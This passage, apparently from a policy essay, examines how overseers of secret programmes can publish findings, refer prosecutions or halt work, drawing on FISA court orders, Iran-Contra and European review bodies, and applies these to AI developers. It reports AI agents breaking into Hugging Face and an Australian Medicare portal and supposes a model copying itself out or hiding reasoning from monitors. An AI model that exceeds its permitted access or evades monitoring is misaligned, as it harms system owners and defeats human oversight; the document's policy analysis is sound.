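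The committee first used the rule in 2018, over two memos. The first, from its Republican chairman, Devin Nunes, accused the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) of misleading the surveillance court to get a warrant against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. On 29 January the committee voted on party lines to publish it, and voted against publishing a Democratic reply. The FBI said publicly that it had grave concerns about omissions that affected the memo's accuracy. But only the President can object under clause 11(g), and the memo helped Trump politically. He declassified it on 2 February, and the committee published it that day.

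The committee voted unanimously on 5 February to publish the Democrats' ten-page reply. This time the White House counsel, Don McGahn, wrote on 9 February that Trump was inclined to declassify the memo but could not because it contained sensitive passages. The rule calls for an objection from the President personally, with a certification about the national interest, so the committee had grounds to argue that McGahn's letter did not count, but it did not make that argument. The Democrats negotiated deletions with the Justice Department, and the memo appeared on 24 February.

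The two memos came from the same committee and drew on much of the same secret evidence. The memo that suited the President reached the public in four days, and the other took 19. Readers could not check either memo against the warrant applications, which the Justice Department did not release until July, and then only with heavy redactions. A majority of overseers could likewise publish the parts of a finding about an AI system that helped its side and keep the rest secret.

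### A member acting alone

Members of Congress can reveal a secret without waiting for a committee, because the Constitution bars anyone from questioning them "in any other Place" for any speech or debate in either house. Courts apply this Speech or Debate Clause to most of what members do as legislators, including votes, committee reports and hearings.

Mike Gravel, a Democratic senator from Alaska, relied on the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause on 29 June 1971. He had a copy of the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, while the government had court orders stopping newspapers from printing more of it. After failing to read it on the Senate floor, he called a night meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings that he chaired, read aloud from the papers for hours, and put the rest in the subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court lifted the orders the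 next day. Gravel then arranged for Beacon Press, a private publisher in Boston, to publish his copy as a book.

When a grand jury called one of Gravel's aides to testify, the senator went to court. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the clause protected Gravel and his aides for what they did at the subcommittee meeting, but not for the arrangement with Beacon Press, which the majority considered outside a legislator's work. Prosecutors could therefore ask the aide about the book and, within limits, about how Gravel had got the papers. The protection is strongest for words spoken in the chamber or a hearing, and a senator who handed the same document to a reporter might have none.

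The clause does not protect members from discipline by their own chamber. The Senate did not discipline Gravel, but five years later it adopted section 8, which requires the ethics committee to investigate unauthorised disclosures of intelligence information. The committee can recommend censure, removal from the Intelligence Committee or expulsion for a senator, and dismissal or punishment for contempt for a member of staff. The Intelligence Committee's own rules (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2025) also protect "committee sensitive" material, including unclassified papers about its confidential business. In 1987 Senator Patrick Leahy admitted that he had left the committee because he had let a reporter see an unclassified draft report on the Iran-Contra affair.

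The day after the committee published its detention summary, Senator Mark Udall, who had just lost re-election, described a still-secret internal CIA review on the Senate floor. He had three weeks left in office, so the Senate could do little to punish him. A senator with years left to serve could lose their committee seat and the access that made the finding possible. The executive might also share less with the whole committee afterwards.

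### Publishing a finding about AI

If an intelligence agency ran the AI system and the committee learned of the problem from the agency, section 8 would apply much as it would to a surveillance programme. The President could object, and the Senate could overrule him.

A company's secrets may fall outside the part of section 8 that involves the President. Suppose a developer directly gave the committee test results showing that its most capable internal model had tried to copy itself to outside computers. If the results were unclassified, the committee could publish them by majority vote after deciding that doing so served the public interest. Neither the President nor the full Senate would have a formal say. The executive branch could not simply classify the results to prevent this, because the order that governs classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or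 controls. But government testers who examined the model could classify their own report. If they sent it to the committee and asked for secrecy, the President would have five days to object.

The committee might not have the results. The resolution limits its investigations to matters within its jurisdiction, which means the government's intelligence activities. The committee would have reason to question a company that sold a model to the NSA, but probably not one that used a model only for its own research. The Senate's commerce or judiciary committee might have a better claim to investigate, but section 8 does not apply to them, and they handle confidential material under their own rules.

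Other limits on disclosure would still bind the overseer:

- Senators and staff on the Intelligence Committee may not reveal committee sensitive material, classified or not, outside the committee without authorisation.
- Federal employees, including any inspectors that an agency sent to a company, risk up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs under the Trade Secrets Act if they reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority.
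- Testers from outside government usually sign confidentiality agreements, and the company can sue them for breaking the agreement or for misusing a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. It does not protect people who tell the public, and a dangerous system may not break any law.

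The second limit covers only disclosures made "without legal authority", so Congress could pass a law that set up cleared inspectors for AI companies and authorised them to publish specified kinds of safety finding without breaching the Trade Secrets Act. The company could still ask for compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data on pesticides, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to protect. The ruling did not stop the government from disclosing, and companies would have weaker claims if the law gave them advance notice of which findings inspectors could publish.

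Publishing a finding about AI could also do harm. If testers got a model to give instructions for making a pathogen, a full account of their method would help others do the same, and a description of weak security around a model's weights would help thieves. Section 8 lets the Senate approve only part of the material, so it could publish the conclusion and withhold the method. But the developer could more easily deny a conclusion published without its evidence, as the arguments over the 2018 memos suggest. Letting a second group of cleared experts check the evidence and publish whether they agreed would partly address this.

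Publication creates the outside pressure that secrecy prevents, but someone with power over the project still has to act to stop the work. After the *New York Times* revealed the NSA's warrantless surveillance in December 2005, the programme continued for more than a year before the administration placed it under the surveillance court, and in 2008 Congress passed a law that permitted much of it. Snowden's exposure of the telephone-records programme in June 2013 led Congress to end it, but the agency kept collecting records until November 2015. During a delay that long, an AI developer could keep using an internal system and would probably build a successor.

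## Referring a case to prosecutors

An overseer who cannot publish a secret finding can show it to a prosecutor. Justice Department lawyers can hold security clearances, so a referral does not break secrecy rules, and it does not require the President's consent or a committee majority. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects someone who reports a company to a prosecutor in this way. But the overseer has no say in what the prosecutor does next.

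### Who must report a crime

When an executive branch agency learns of a possible federal crime by a government officer or employee, Section 535(b) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code requires the agency's head or the person who found the evidence to report it promptly to the Attorney General. President Reagan's 1981 Executive Order 12333, which still governs the intelligence agencies, also requires agency heads to report possible crimes by their own employees, and specified crimes by anyone else, under procedures they agree with the Attorney General. Inspectors general have a wider duty to report any federal crime they have reasonable grounds to suspect, including crimes by contractors.

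None of these rules applies to Congress. A committee that finds evidence of a crime can send it to the Justice Department with a letter, but the department does not have to investigate or reply. In December 2022 the House committee on the attack on the Capitol referred Donald Trump for four offences, including inciting an insurrection. A special counsel was already investigating Trump, and the charges he brought the following August did not include insurrection.

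Prosecutors have a choice even in cases of contempt of Congress. If a witness defies a subpoena, either house can certify the matter to a federal prosecutor, "whose duty it shall be" under the statute to take it to a grand jury, but the Justice Department maintains that it may decline. It prosecuted two of Trump's former advisers for contempt in the inquiry into the Capitol attack and declined to prosecute two others. If an AI company ignored a committee's subpoena, its risk of prosecution would therefore depend partly on the administration's view of the company.

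### Secrets as a defence

Richard Helms directed the CIA from 1966 to 1973. In September 1970 President Nixon ordered him to keep Salvador Allende, a socialist who had just come first in Chile's presidential election, from taking office. The agency spent money on the effort and contacted military plotters. In February 1973, when the Senate was considering Helms for ambassador to Iran, a senator asked him whether the CIA had tried to overthrow the government of Chile, and he answered, "No, sir."

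Since 1954, an understanding with the Justice Department had let the CIA decide whether to report crimes by its officers. William Colby, a later director, nevertheless took Helms's testimony to the department in December 1974, after some of his staff pressed him to. The department spent almost three years on the case. A perjury trial would have exposed the agency's files on Chile, which Helms's lawyer intended to use. In October 1977 Helms pleaded no contest to two misdemeanours of failing to testify fully to Congress. The judge suspended a two-year prison sentence and fined him $2,000, which retired CIA officers raised for him at a lunch.

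Lawyers call this kind of threat "graymail": a defendant who knows secrets warns that a fair trial will reveal them, and the government has to decide whether the conviction is worth it. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to settle such questions before the trial starts. It works in steps:

1. When prosecutors hand evidence to the defence, the judge may let them delete classified details or give a summary instead.
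2. The defendant must say before trial which secrets he expects to reveal.
3. The judge decides, in a closed hearing if the Attorney General asks for one, which of those secrets are relevant and admissible.
4. Prosecutors may offer a substitute, such as a summary or an admission of the fact the secret would prove. The judge must accept it if it leaves the defendant substantially the same ability to defend himself.
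5. If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure by signing an affidavit. The judge then normally dismisses the charges, although he may choose a lighter penalty, such as dropping some of them.

The Act prevents surprise disclosures at trial, but the government can still lose a case to protect a secret. This happened in the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica who had helped supply the Contras. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel for the Iran-Contra affair, charged him with obstruction and lying to investigators. Fernandez said he needed to reveal the locations of CIA stations and some of the agency's programmes in Costa Rica to defend himself. The judge agreed and found the government's proposed substitutes inadequate. Attorney General Richard Thornburgh signed an affidavit forbidding disclosure, and the judge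 dismissed the case in November 1989. Walsh protested that much of the information was already public. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1990.

Walsh was independent of the administration, but Attorney General Thornburgh still controlled the secrets Walsh needed. Thornburgh may have had good reasons for withholding them, but the executive branch could end the prosecution of one of its own officers by declining to release information about that officer's work.

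A case about a government AI project could run into the same problem. Suppose an official told an inspector general that an AI system on classified networks could not act without human approval, but the logs showed that it had. The official's lawyers might argue that he had reason to believe his statement, and ask to show the jury how the approval controls worked. If a judge found that a summary was not an adequate substitute, the Attorney General would have to reveal part of the system's design or drop the charge.

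A private developer could not end a trial this way by citing its trade secrets. The Act covers only classified information, and a judge can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the evidence. This would change if the government classified the developer's work.

### Iran-Contra and the price of testimony

Walsh charged 14 people and convicted 11 of them, most for lying to Congress or investigators or for hiding evidence. Courts later overturned the two best-known convictions, those of Oliver North and John Poindexter. In 1987 Congress had wanted both men to explain the affair on television, but they invoked their right not to incriminate themselves. The committees then obtained court orders granting them immunity. These orders required the two men to testify but barred prosecutors from using their testimony, or any evidence that came from it, against them.

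Walsh's staff sealed the evidence they already had and avoided news of the hearings. Juries convicted North of three felonies in 1989 and Poindexter of five in 1990. But many of the trial witnesses had watched the hearings, and the appeals court ruled that prosecutors had to show that the immunised testimony had not influenced what those witnesses said. At a hearing in September 1991, Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor as national security adviser, said that North's testimony had influenced his own. Walsh dropped the case against North, and the appeals court reversed Poindexter's convictions two months later. On Christmas Eve 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six others, two of whom had not yet stood trial.

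An overseer who can compel answers should therefore decide early whether a prosecution matters more than a quick explanation. Congress chose the explanation, which was defensible because the public learned in weeks what a trial might have taken years to establish. The conflict is milder for a company, because corporations have no right against self-incrimination. An inspector can demand training logs and internal messages without giving anyone immunity, and prosecutors can use them later.

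Judges appointed independent counsels such as Walsh under a 1978 statute that Congress allowed to lapse in 1999. The Attorney General now appoints special counsels instead, under Justice Department regulations, and can remove them for cause.

### A referral against the overseers

The 2014 dispute over the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on CIA detention led to referrals against both the agency and the committee's staff. The staff had worked at a CIA site, on computers the agency supplied, where they found an internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms. The CIA searched the committee's side of the network to learn how they had got it. The agency's inspector general referred the search to the Justice Department, and its acting general counsel referred the committee's staff. The acting general counsel had been a lawyer for the unit that ran the detention programme, and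 the committee's report named him more than 1,600 times, according to Senator Feinstein. She told the Senate that she regarded his referral as a possible attempt to intimidate her staff.

The Justice Department announced in July that it would not open a criminal investigation of either side. Three weeks later the CIA's inspector general reported that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the Senate Intelligence Committee's files. The agency's director apologised to the committee's leaders, but a review board he appointed recommended no discipline.

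The staff members suffered no formal penalty, but for months they faced possible prosecution while negotiating with the agency over the report. People with security clearances are unusually exposed to prosecution because mishandling a document can itself be a crime. An agency or company under inspection could accuse its inspectors of taking material they weren't permitted to take, which would hamper them even if prosecutors eventually dismissed the accusation. Written rules on what inspectors may copy and keep would make such an accusation harder to support.

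### What crime would it be?

Lying is the easiest offence to imagine. It is a federal crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government, and the penalty is up to five years in prison. The law covers statements to agency inspectors and authorised congressional investigations. It would probably not cover a company that misled private testers it had hired, unless a government agency was relying on their work. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison.

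A government project could also break surveillance law. Officials who intentionally wiretap outside the 1978 Act commit a crime, even if they use an AI system to do it.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a poor fit for cases where an AI agent breaks into someone else's systems. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, says in Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not look to a charge under the present statute. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at the AI companies told the agents to attack anyone. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts of OpenAI's incidents would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The difference matters because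 a company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, but courts have not extended that rule to software.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks the companies' defence weakens with each incident, since a developer that has seen its agents hack once can no longer claim it didn't know they might. Knowing that something might happen is still closer to recklessness than to intent, so this argument alone probably would not secure a conviction. Senator Rockefeller's letter to Cheney had no effect on the NSA programme, but a similar letter from a cleared overseer to a company could matter a good deal in a trial. If it warned that a particular system had tried to break out of its test environment, and the system later succeeded, the dated letter would be strong evidence of what the managers knew.

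Breach of a reporting law is a more promising charge, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Under American consumer law, companies must tell the government about dangerous products, and wilfully failing to do so is a crime. In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives of failing to report that dehumidifiers their company had sold were prone to catching fire. The state laws on frontier AI models mostly provide for civil penalties instead.

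Many of the findings that would most worry an overseer involve no crime. For example, a company might learn that its best internal model hides its reasoning from monitors, or could help an amateur make a pathogen, and still keep using it to write code. If nobody lied about it and no reporting duty applied, a prosecutor would have nothing to charge.

### After the AI intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions by their own systems. On 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its evidence (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*).

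Federal prosecutors have shown less interest. By late September the FBI had announced no investigation, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). FBI director Kash Patel told Senator Josh Hawley that the bureau should pursue people who build such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That test would leave out every company that had disclosed an accident. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department would investigate anyone in AI who violated criminal law.

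Hawley opened his own inquiry on 9 September through a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer. He accused the company of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving, which, if true, would bear directly on criminal intent. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the independent assessment he cited, by the research organisation METR, did not establish when OpenAI became aware. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that the company would fully comply, since it had answered an earlier House request a week late and only in part. Hawley can publish a report or refer his evidence to the Justice Department, which has so far announced no case.

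The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas on 14 October. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that each is more than 50 pages long and covers the incidents, privacy policies and marketing. The subpoenas are civil. The FTC can seek court orders and money, but it must send any criminal case to the Justice Department. It has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

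The states have gone further. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October, and California filed its own civil suit on 16 November. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public. California also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation, and it wants damages and an order to stop the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found. Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies over what she called the apparent infiltration of banks by AI agents. NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*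 notes that the investigation may not lead to charges.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in Australia got into an old government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. OpenAI noticed on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, by emailing a general address for reporting security flaws. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). He said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which had let it report another intrusion to a state government within 48 hours.

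The Australian case seems to have stalled because nobody referred it to police. Federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to a news story that HeadTopics republished as *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. According to the same story, the agent broke no current law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether this was why OpenAI had avoided charges.

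On 10 November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its AI model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone intended the harm. Proving intent is the main obstacle under the American hacking law. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, and a new offence would normally apply only to conduct after it took effect.

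### What a prosecution can stop

Prosecutors rarely try to shut down an operation, but an investigation can lead to a shutdown. Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons. The Energy Department owned it, and Rockwell International ran it under contract. The department had long resisted outside enforcement of environmental law at its weapons plants. On 6 June 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency arrived with a search warrant. Investigators suspected, among other things, that Rockwell was secretly burning hazardous waste at night. Prosecutors never charged Rockwell with that, but they found other violations.

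The warrant let the agents take samples and documents but did not require the plant to stop, and production continued for some months. In late 1989 the Energy Department suspended plutonium work because of safety problems, and the plant never made weapon cores again. The department also replaced Rockwell with another contractor. Some of the safety problems predated the raid, so the raid was probably only one cause of the halt, although it made the plant's condition much harder to ignore.

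In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Grand jurors had wanted to charge individuals at both Rockwell and the Energy Department, but the prosecutor refused. The jurors wrote their own report, and when a judge withheld it, a Denver weekly printed leaked parts.

A raid on an AI company could produce evidence just as quickly, but it would be less likely to stop the work. The Energy Department owned Rocky Flats and could shut it down, whereas an AI developer owns its systems. Agents who copied the company's records would leave the model running, and removing some servers would do little if the company kept the weights in other data centres.

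A judge can set conditions on how a convicted company operates. In 2016 a jury convicted the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation of a gas explosion that killed eight people. The judge put the company on probation for five years with an outside monitor. After the company's power lines started wildfires, a new judge added conditions about clearing trees near the lines. As the probation ended in January 2022, he wrote that the company remained "a continuing menace to California". A court could require a convicted AI developer to admit inspectors or to limit what its internal systems may do, but only after the developer had committed a crime and been convicted, which might take years. Nearly three years passed between the raid on Rocky Flats and Rockwell's plea.

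Prosecution probably works more by deterring people than by punishing them. The $18.5 million Rockwell paid was modest for a large defence contractor, and Helms's fine cost him nothing. But a prison sentence falls on a particular person, and neither a company nor its customers can absorb it. A President can pardon federal crimes, as Bush did in 1992, but not state ones. An engineer who could go to prison for giving an inspector false test results has a strong personal reason to tell the truth, even if the system itself breaks no law.

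## Overseers who can stop secret work in surveillance, biodefence and drug trials

Some overseers can order confidential work to stop without waiting for a crime or a vote in Congress. In the United States, the surveillance court can stop wiretaps, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can stop research on dangerous germs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop drug trials. The Netherlands and Germany have review bodies that can stop their intelligence services from spying on someone.

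### The surveillance court's short permissions

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven federal judges, whom the Chief Justice chooses for terms of up to seven years. A single judge usually decides each application in secret, after hearing only from the government. The judge can approve it, refuse it or demand changes. In an emergency the Attorney General can start a wiretap at once, but must apply to the court within seven days and end the wiretap if the judge refuses.

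Each permission ends on a set date unless the court renews it. Under the U.S. Code, an ordinary order lasts up to 90 days and an order aimed at a foreign power lasts up to a year. In 2024 Congress raised the limit for orders against foreign agents who are not Americans from 120 days to a year, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

Court permission for surveillance expires, so a judge can end any surveillance that requires it without finding that the agency did anything wrong. If the government cannot justify continuing, or does not apply for renewal in time, any further intentional wiretapping is a crime.

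The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court seldom rejects an application outright. From 1979 to 2012 it turned down about a dozen of nearly 34,000, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Judge Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in 2013 that the court had required substantial changes to about 24% of applications over three months of that year. Both figures are probably accurate, since the government has good reason to fix or withdraw a weak application before a judge rejects it. But they mostly concern orders against particular targets. The court had much more trouble with programmes that collected records in bulk, because it had to judge large technical systems from the government's descriptions of them.

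### Judge Walton's 2009 order

The telephone-records programme that Snowden exposed in 2013 had operated with the court's permission since May 2006. Every day, phone companies sent the NSA records of almost all American calls, including the numbers, times and durations but not the conversations. The court had to approve the programme again about every 90 days, according to *In re Application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation for an Order*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online summary of one renewal.

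Nearly all the records belonged to people who were not suspected of anything, so the court restricted their use with rules the government had proposed. Analysts had to start each search from a phone number, and they needed a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to particular terrorist groups.

On 15 January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule. Every day, an automated "alert list" compared incoming records with 17,835 numbers that interested the agency's analysts, but only 1,935 of those numbers had passed the suspicion test. *Report of the US* (2009) records that the NSA shut the list down on 24 January.

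The court had not known because, since August 2006, the NSA's reports had wrongly told it that the foreign numbers on the list met the test. An NSA lawyer had sent colleagues a draft of the first report and asked them to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected it, and the NSA used a similar description in every later report, through about ten renewals. The agency later explained that no single person had understood the whole system.

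In his order of 2 March, Walton rejected the NSA's explanation that some staff thought the rule covered only "archived" data (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). He also listed other violations. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched with 2,373 unchecked numbers without realising that they were searching the phone records. The NSA then changed its software and retrained its staff, but two analysts went on to use another 280 unchecked numbers. Walton concluded that this safeguard had been broken so often that it had "never functioned effectively". The government asked him to take no further action because it had installed new technical controls. He refused because earlier technical fixes had failed.

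His order let the NSA keep collecting the records but stopped it from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved each search. If there was an imminent threat to someone's life, the NSA could search without approval, but the government had to notify the court in writing by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Technical staff could still use the data to test repairs.

Walton said he let the collection continue because the government had repeatedly told the court under oath that the programme was vital to national security, and he thought ending it at once would be imprudent. But he was not convinced it was worth keeping. In nearly three years the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports from the programme, and the government's three examples of results were all preliminary investigations. He required an affidavit from the FBI's director on the programme's value, a full account of the violations,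 and proof that the technical fixes worked before he would consider restoring normal access.

The court issued the order 46 days after the first notice, and the order stayed in force for six months. Meanwhile, the NSA's review of its own systems found more problems. In June, according to another summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government disclosed that the NSA had put search results into a database that other intelligence agencies could open. The court began requiring weekly reports on any results that left the agency. On 3 September, after receiving the government's final report, it lifted the case-by-case rule.

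A week later Bauman (2009), an NSA official, told congressional staff in *Congressional Notification* that the renewal showed the agency was "regaining the Court's confidence". On 23 September the NSA told the court that it had mishandled the data again, this time by sending search results to staff without the required training. Walton was "deeply troubled" and ordered officials to a hearing five days later, but did not bring back the case-by-case rule.

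The congressional intelligence and judiciary committees began learning of the violations in February 2009. The public learned of them four years later, when the government released the papers after Snowden's leak. ACLU's *Primary Order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2013) dates the release of the September order to 10 September 2013. In *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501*, Clapper (2013), then Director of National Intelligence, blamed complex technology and misunderstandings between parts of the agency, and said the false statements to the court were unintentional. Walton's order does not contradict that, but the false statements still kept the court from enforcing its main rule for more than two years.

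### The 2011 ruling on internet collection

Under Section 702 of the surveillance act, which Congress added in 2008, the court reviews agencies' rules once a year rather than approving individual targets. The rules cover how agencies choose foreigners abroad as targets and how they handle the messages they collect, which include many to and from Americans.

On 2 May 2011, while Judge John Bates was considering that year's renewal, the government told him for the first time that the NSA's "upstream" collection had been taking in whole "transactions", bundles of data that can contain several separate messages. Upstream collection takes messages as they cross the internet, whereas the rest come from internet companies. One message in a bundle might concern a target while the others were emails between Americans with no connection to him.

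The law gave Bates 30 days to decide. He extended the deadline twice at the government's request, and then a third time, to 10 October. The collection continued because the law let the agencies keep using an existing permission while the court reviewed the next one. Bates used the time to ask written questions and hold a hearing, and the NSA examined a representative sample of its collection by hand. The Japan Times' *NSA email collection violated law* (2013) reports the resulting estimate of up to 56,000 purely domestic messages a year.

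The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011), which Bates issued on 3 October, found that the NSA's rules for keeping and using certain bundles violated both the surveillance act and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. He ordered the government to correct the rules within 30 days or stop collecting those bundles. The rest of the Section 702 programme was unaffected, and upstream collection supplied only about 9% of the internet messages the NSA obtained under that law.

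He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major programme. The earlier two concerned the alert list and the bulk collection of internet records, which the court had first approved in 2004 after Comey refused to certify it. The government had since reported that almost every record the NSA gathered under that permission included some data the court had not authorised.

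The government considered an appeal but decided to change the programme instead, according to *The NSA Documents, Part III* (Wittes and Chong, 2013). On 31 October it submitted new rules that required the NSA to set aside the bundles most likely to contain Americans' messages and let only specially trained analysts open them. If an analyst found a purely domestic message, the NSA had to delete the whole bundle. It could keep the other bundles for two years, down from at least five under the old rules.

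The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court called the changes a substantial improvement when it approved them in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2011). The approval came on 30 November, 58 days after the ruling, according to another case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The NSA could not use the same method to separate the bundles it had gathered under earlier permissions, and in 2012 it decided to delete the older upstream material it could identify.

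The 30-day limit evidently made the government act quickly, since it produced its new rules in 28 days. Most of the delay came earlier. Bates needed five months to find out what the NSA was collecting, and the agency had been collecting bundles since before the court first approved a Section 702 programme in 2008. The public learned of the ruling in August 2013, nearly two years after he signed it.

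### Withholding renewal, and granting it anyway

The court used the annual renewal more forcefully a few years later. In October 2016 the government disclosed that NSA analysts had been searching upstream data for Americans' messages, which the 2011 rules prohibited. The court delayed its approval while the government investigated. In April 2017, to settle the matter, the NSA stopped collecting messages that mentioned a target but were not to or from one. It announced the change, and the court's opinion came out within weeks. The judge had not ordered the NSA to end this collection, but the agency needed her approval for everything else it did under Section 702.

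The March 2026 renewal showed the weakness of a yearly permission. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) describes the court's opinion of 17 March, which is still secret and which Senator Wyden has complained about. The court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law has required since 2024, but still authorised another year of collection. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing, and no outcome is public. Federal law required the administration to publish the opinion, or a summary of its legal conclusions, by 13 September, but it had done neither by 27 October.

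Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but collection may continue until the court's authorisation runs out, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The authorisation ends on 17 March 2027, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026), from the newsletter Banner and Backbone. The newsletter also reports that the new intelligence director told Congress the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected. Congress had used an expiry date to force a decision on the law, but missing it had little immediate effect because the court's order lasted a year.

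### The Dutch and German review bodies

In the Netherlands, an intelligence service that wants to hack a computer or tap a telephone must usually get a minister's approval, and then the Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB, its Dutch initials) decides whether that approval was lawful. The TIB, which began work in May 2018, has three members, at least two of them experienced former judges. If it finds the approval unlawful, the approval lapses and the operation cannot start. Most approvals last up to three months. In urgent cases a service may begin before the TIB has ruled, but if the TIB rules against it, the service must normally destroy what it collected.

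A second Dutch body, the Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD), checks operations that have already begun. Its oversight department could traditionally only advise, but its complaints department has been able to give binding rulings since 2018. In 2020 the oversight department concluded that the services had unlawfully kept large sets of hacked data, mostly about people of no interest to them, and recommended deletion. The ministers refused. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, then complained about the data, and in June 2022 the complaints department ordered the services to destroy five of the sets. The legal arguments had changed little since 2020, but this time the ministers had to comply.

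A temporary Dutch law, in force since July 2024, lets the CTIVD's oversight department issue binding orders to stop operations in progress and delete data in investigations of countries that run hacking campaigns against the Netherlands. Ministers can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. In exchange, the services need less detailed permission at the start. They had complained that the TIB's advance checks were too slow for fast-moving hacking operations. Bert Hubert, a technical expert on the TIB, resigned over the plan in 2022 because he thought it would weaken those checks.

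Germany's G 10 Commission, named after Article 10 of the constitution, which protects private communications, can stop wiretaps by the intelligence services. The interior ministry must report the wiretaps it orders to the commission, normally before they start, and must immediately cancel any that the commission finds unlawful or unnecessary. The orders last up to three months, and the ministry can renew them. Commission members decide in secret, but a parliamentary panel publishes yearly figures on the surveillance. That panel can question officials, read files and, with a two-thirds majority, publish criticism, but it cannot stop an operation.

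For years, Germany's foreign intelligence service could monitor foreigners abroad without independent approval. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that German privacy rights protect these people too, and that an independent body with the power to make final decisions must oversee the surveillance. Parliament created the Independent Control Council, which started work in 2022. Six senior judges or federal prosecutors review the service's main collection orders in advance, and an order lapses if they do not confirm that it is lawful. Separate staff carry out inspections, and if the service disputes one of their objections, they can take it to the six for a binding ruling.

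An overseer with binding power may still be denied the facts. In 2015 it emerged that the German service had been searching its collected data with terms supplied by the NSA, some of which targeted European governments and companies. The G 10 Commission asked to see the list, and the government refused. The commission sued, but the Constitutional Court dismissed the case in 2016 because the commission lacked standing.

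A US advisory board had a similar experience to the Dutch oversight department. In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency whose members hold security clearances, concluded that the NSA's telephone-records programme lacked a sound legal basis and should end. The surveillance court kept renewing the programme until Congress ended it.

### The shutdown at Fort Detrick

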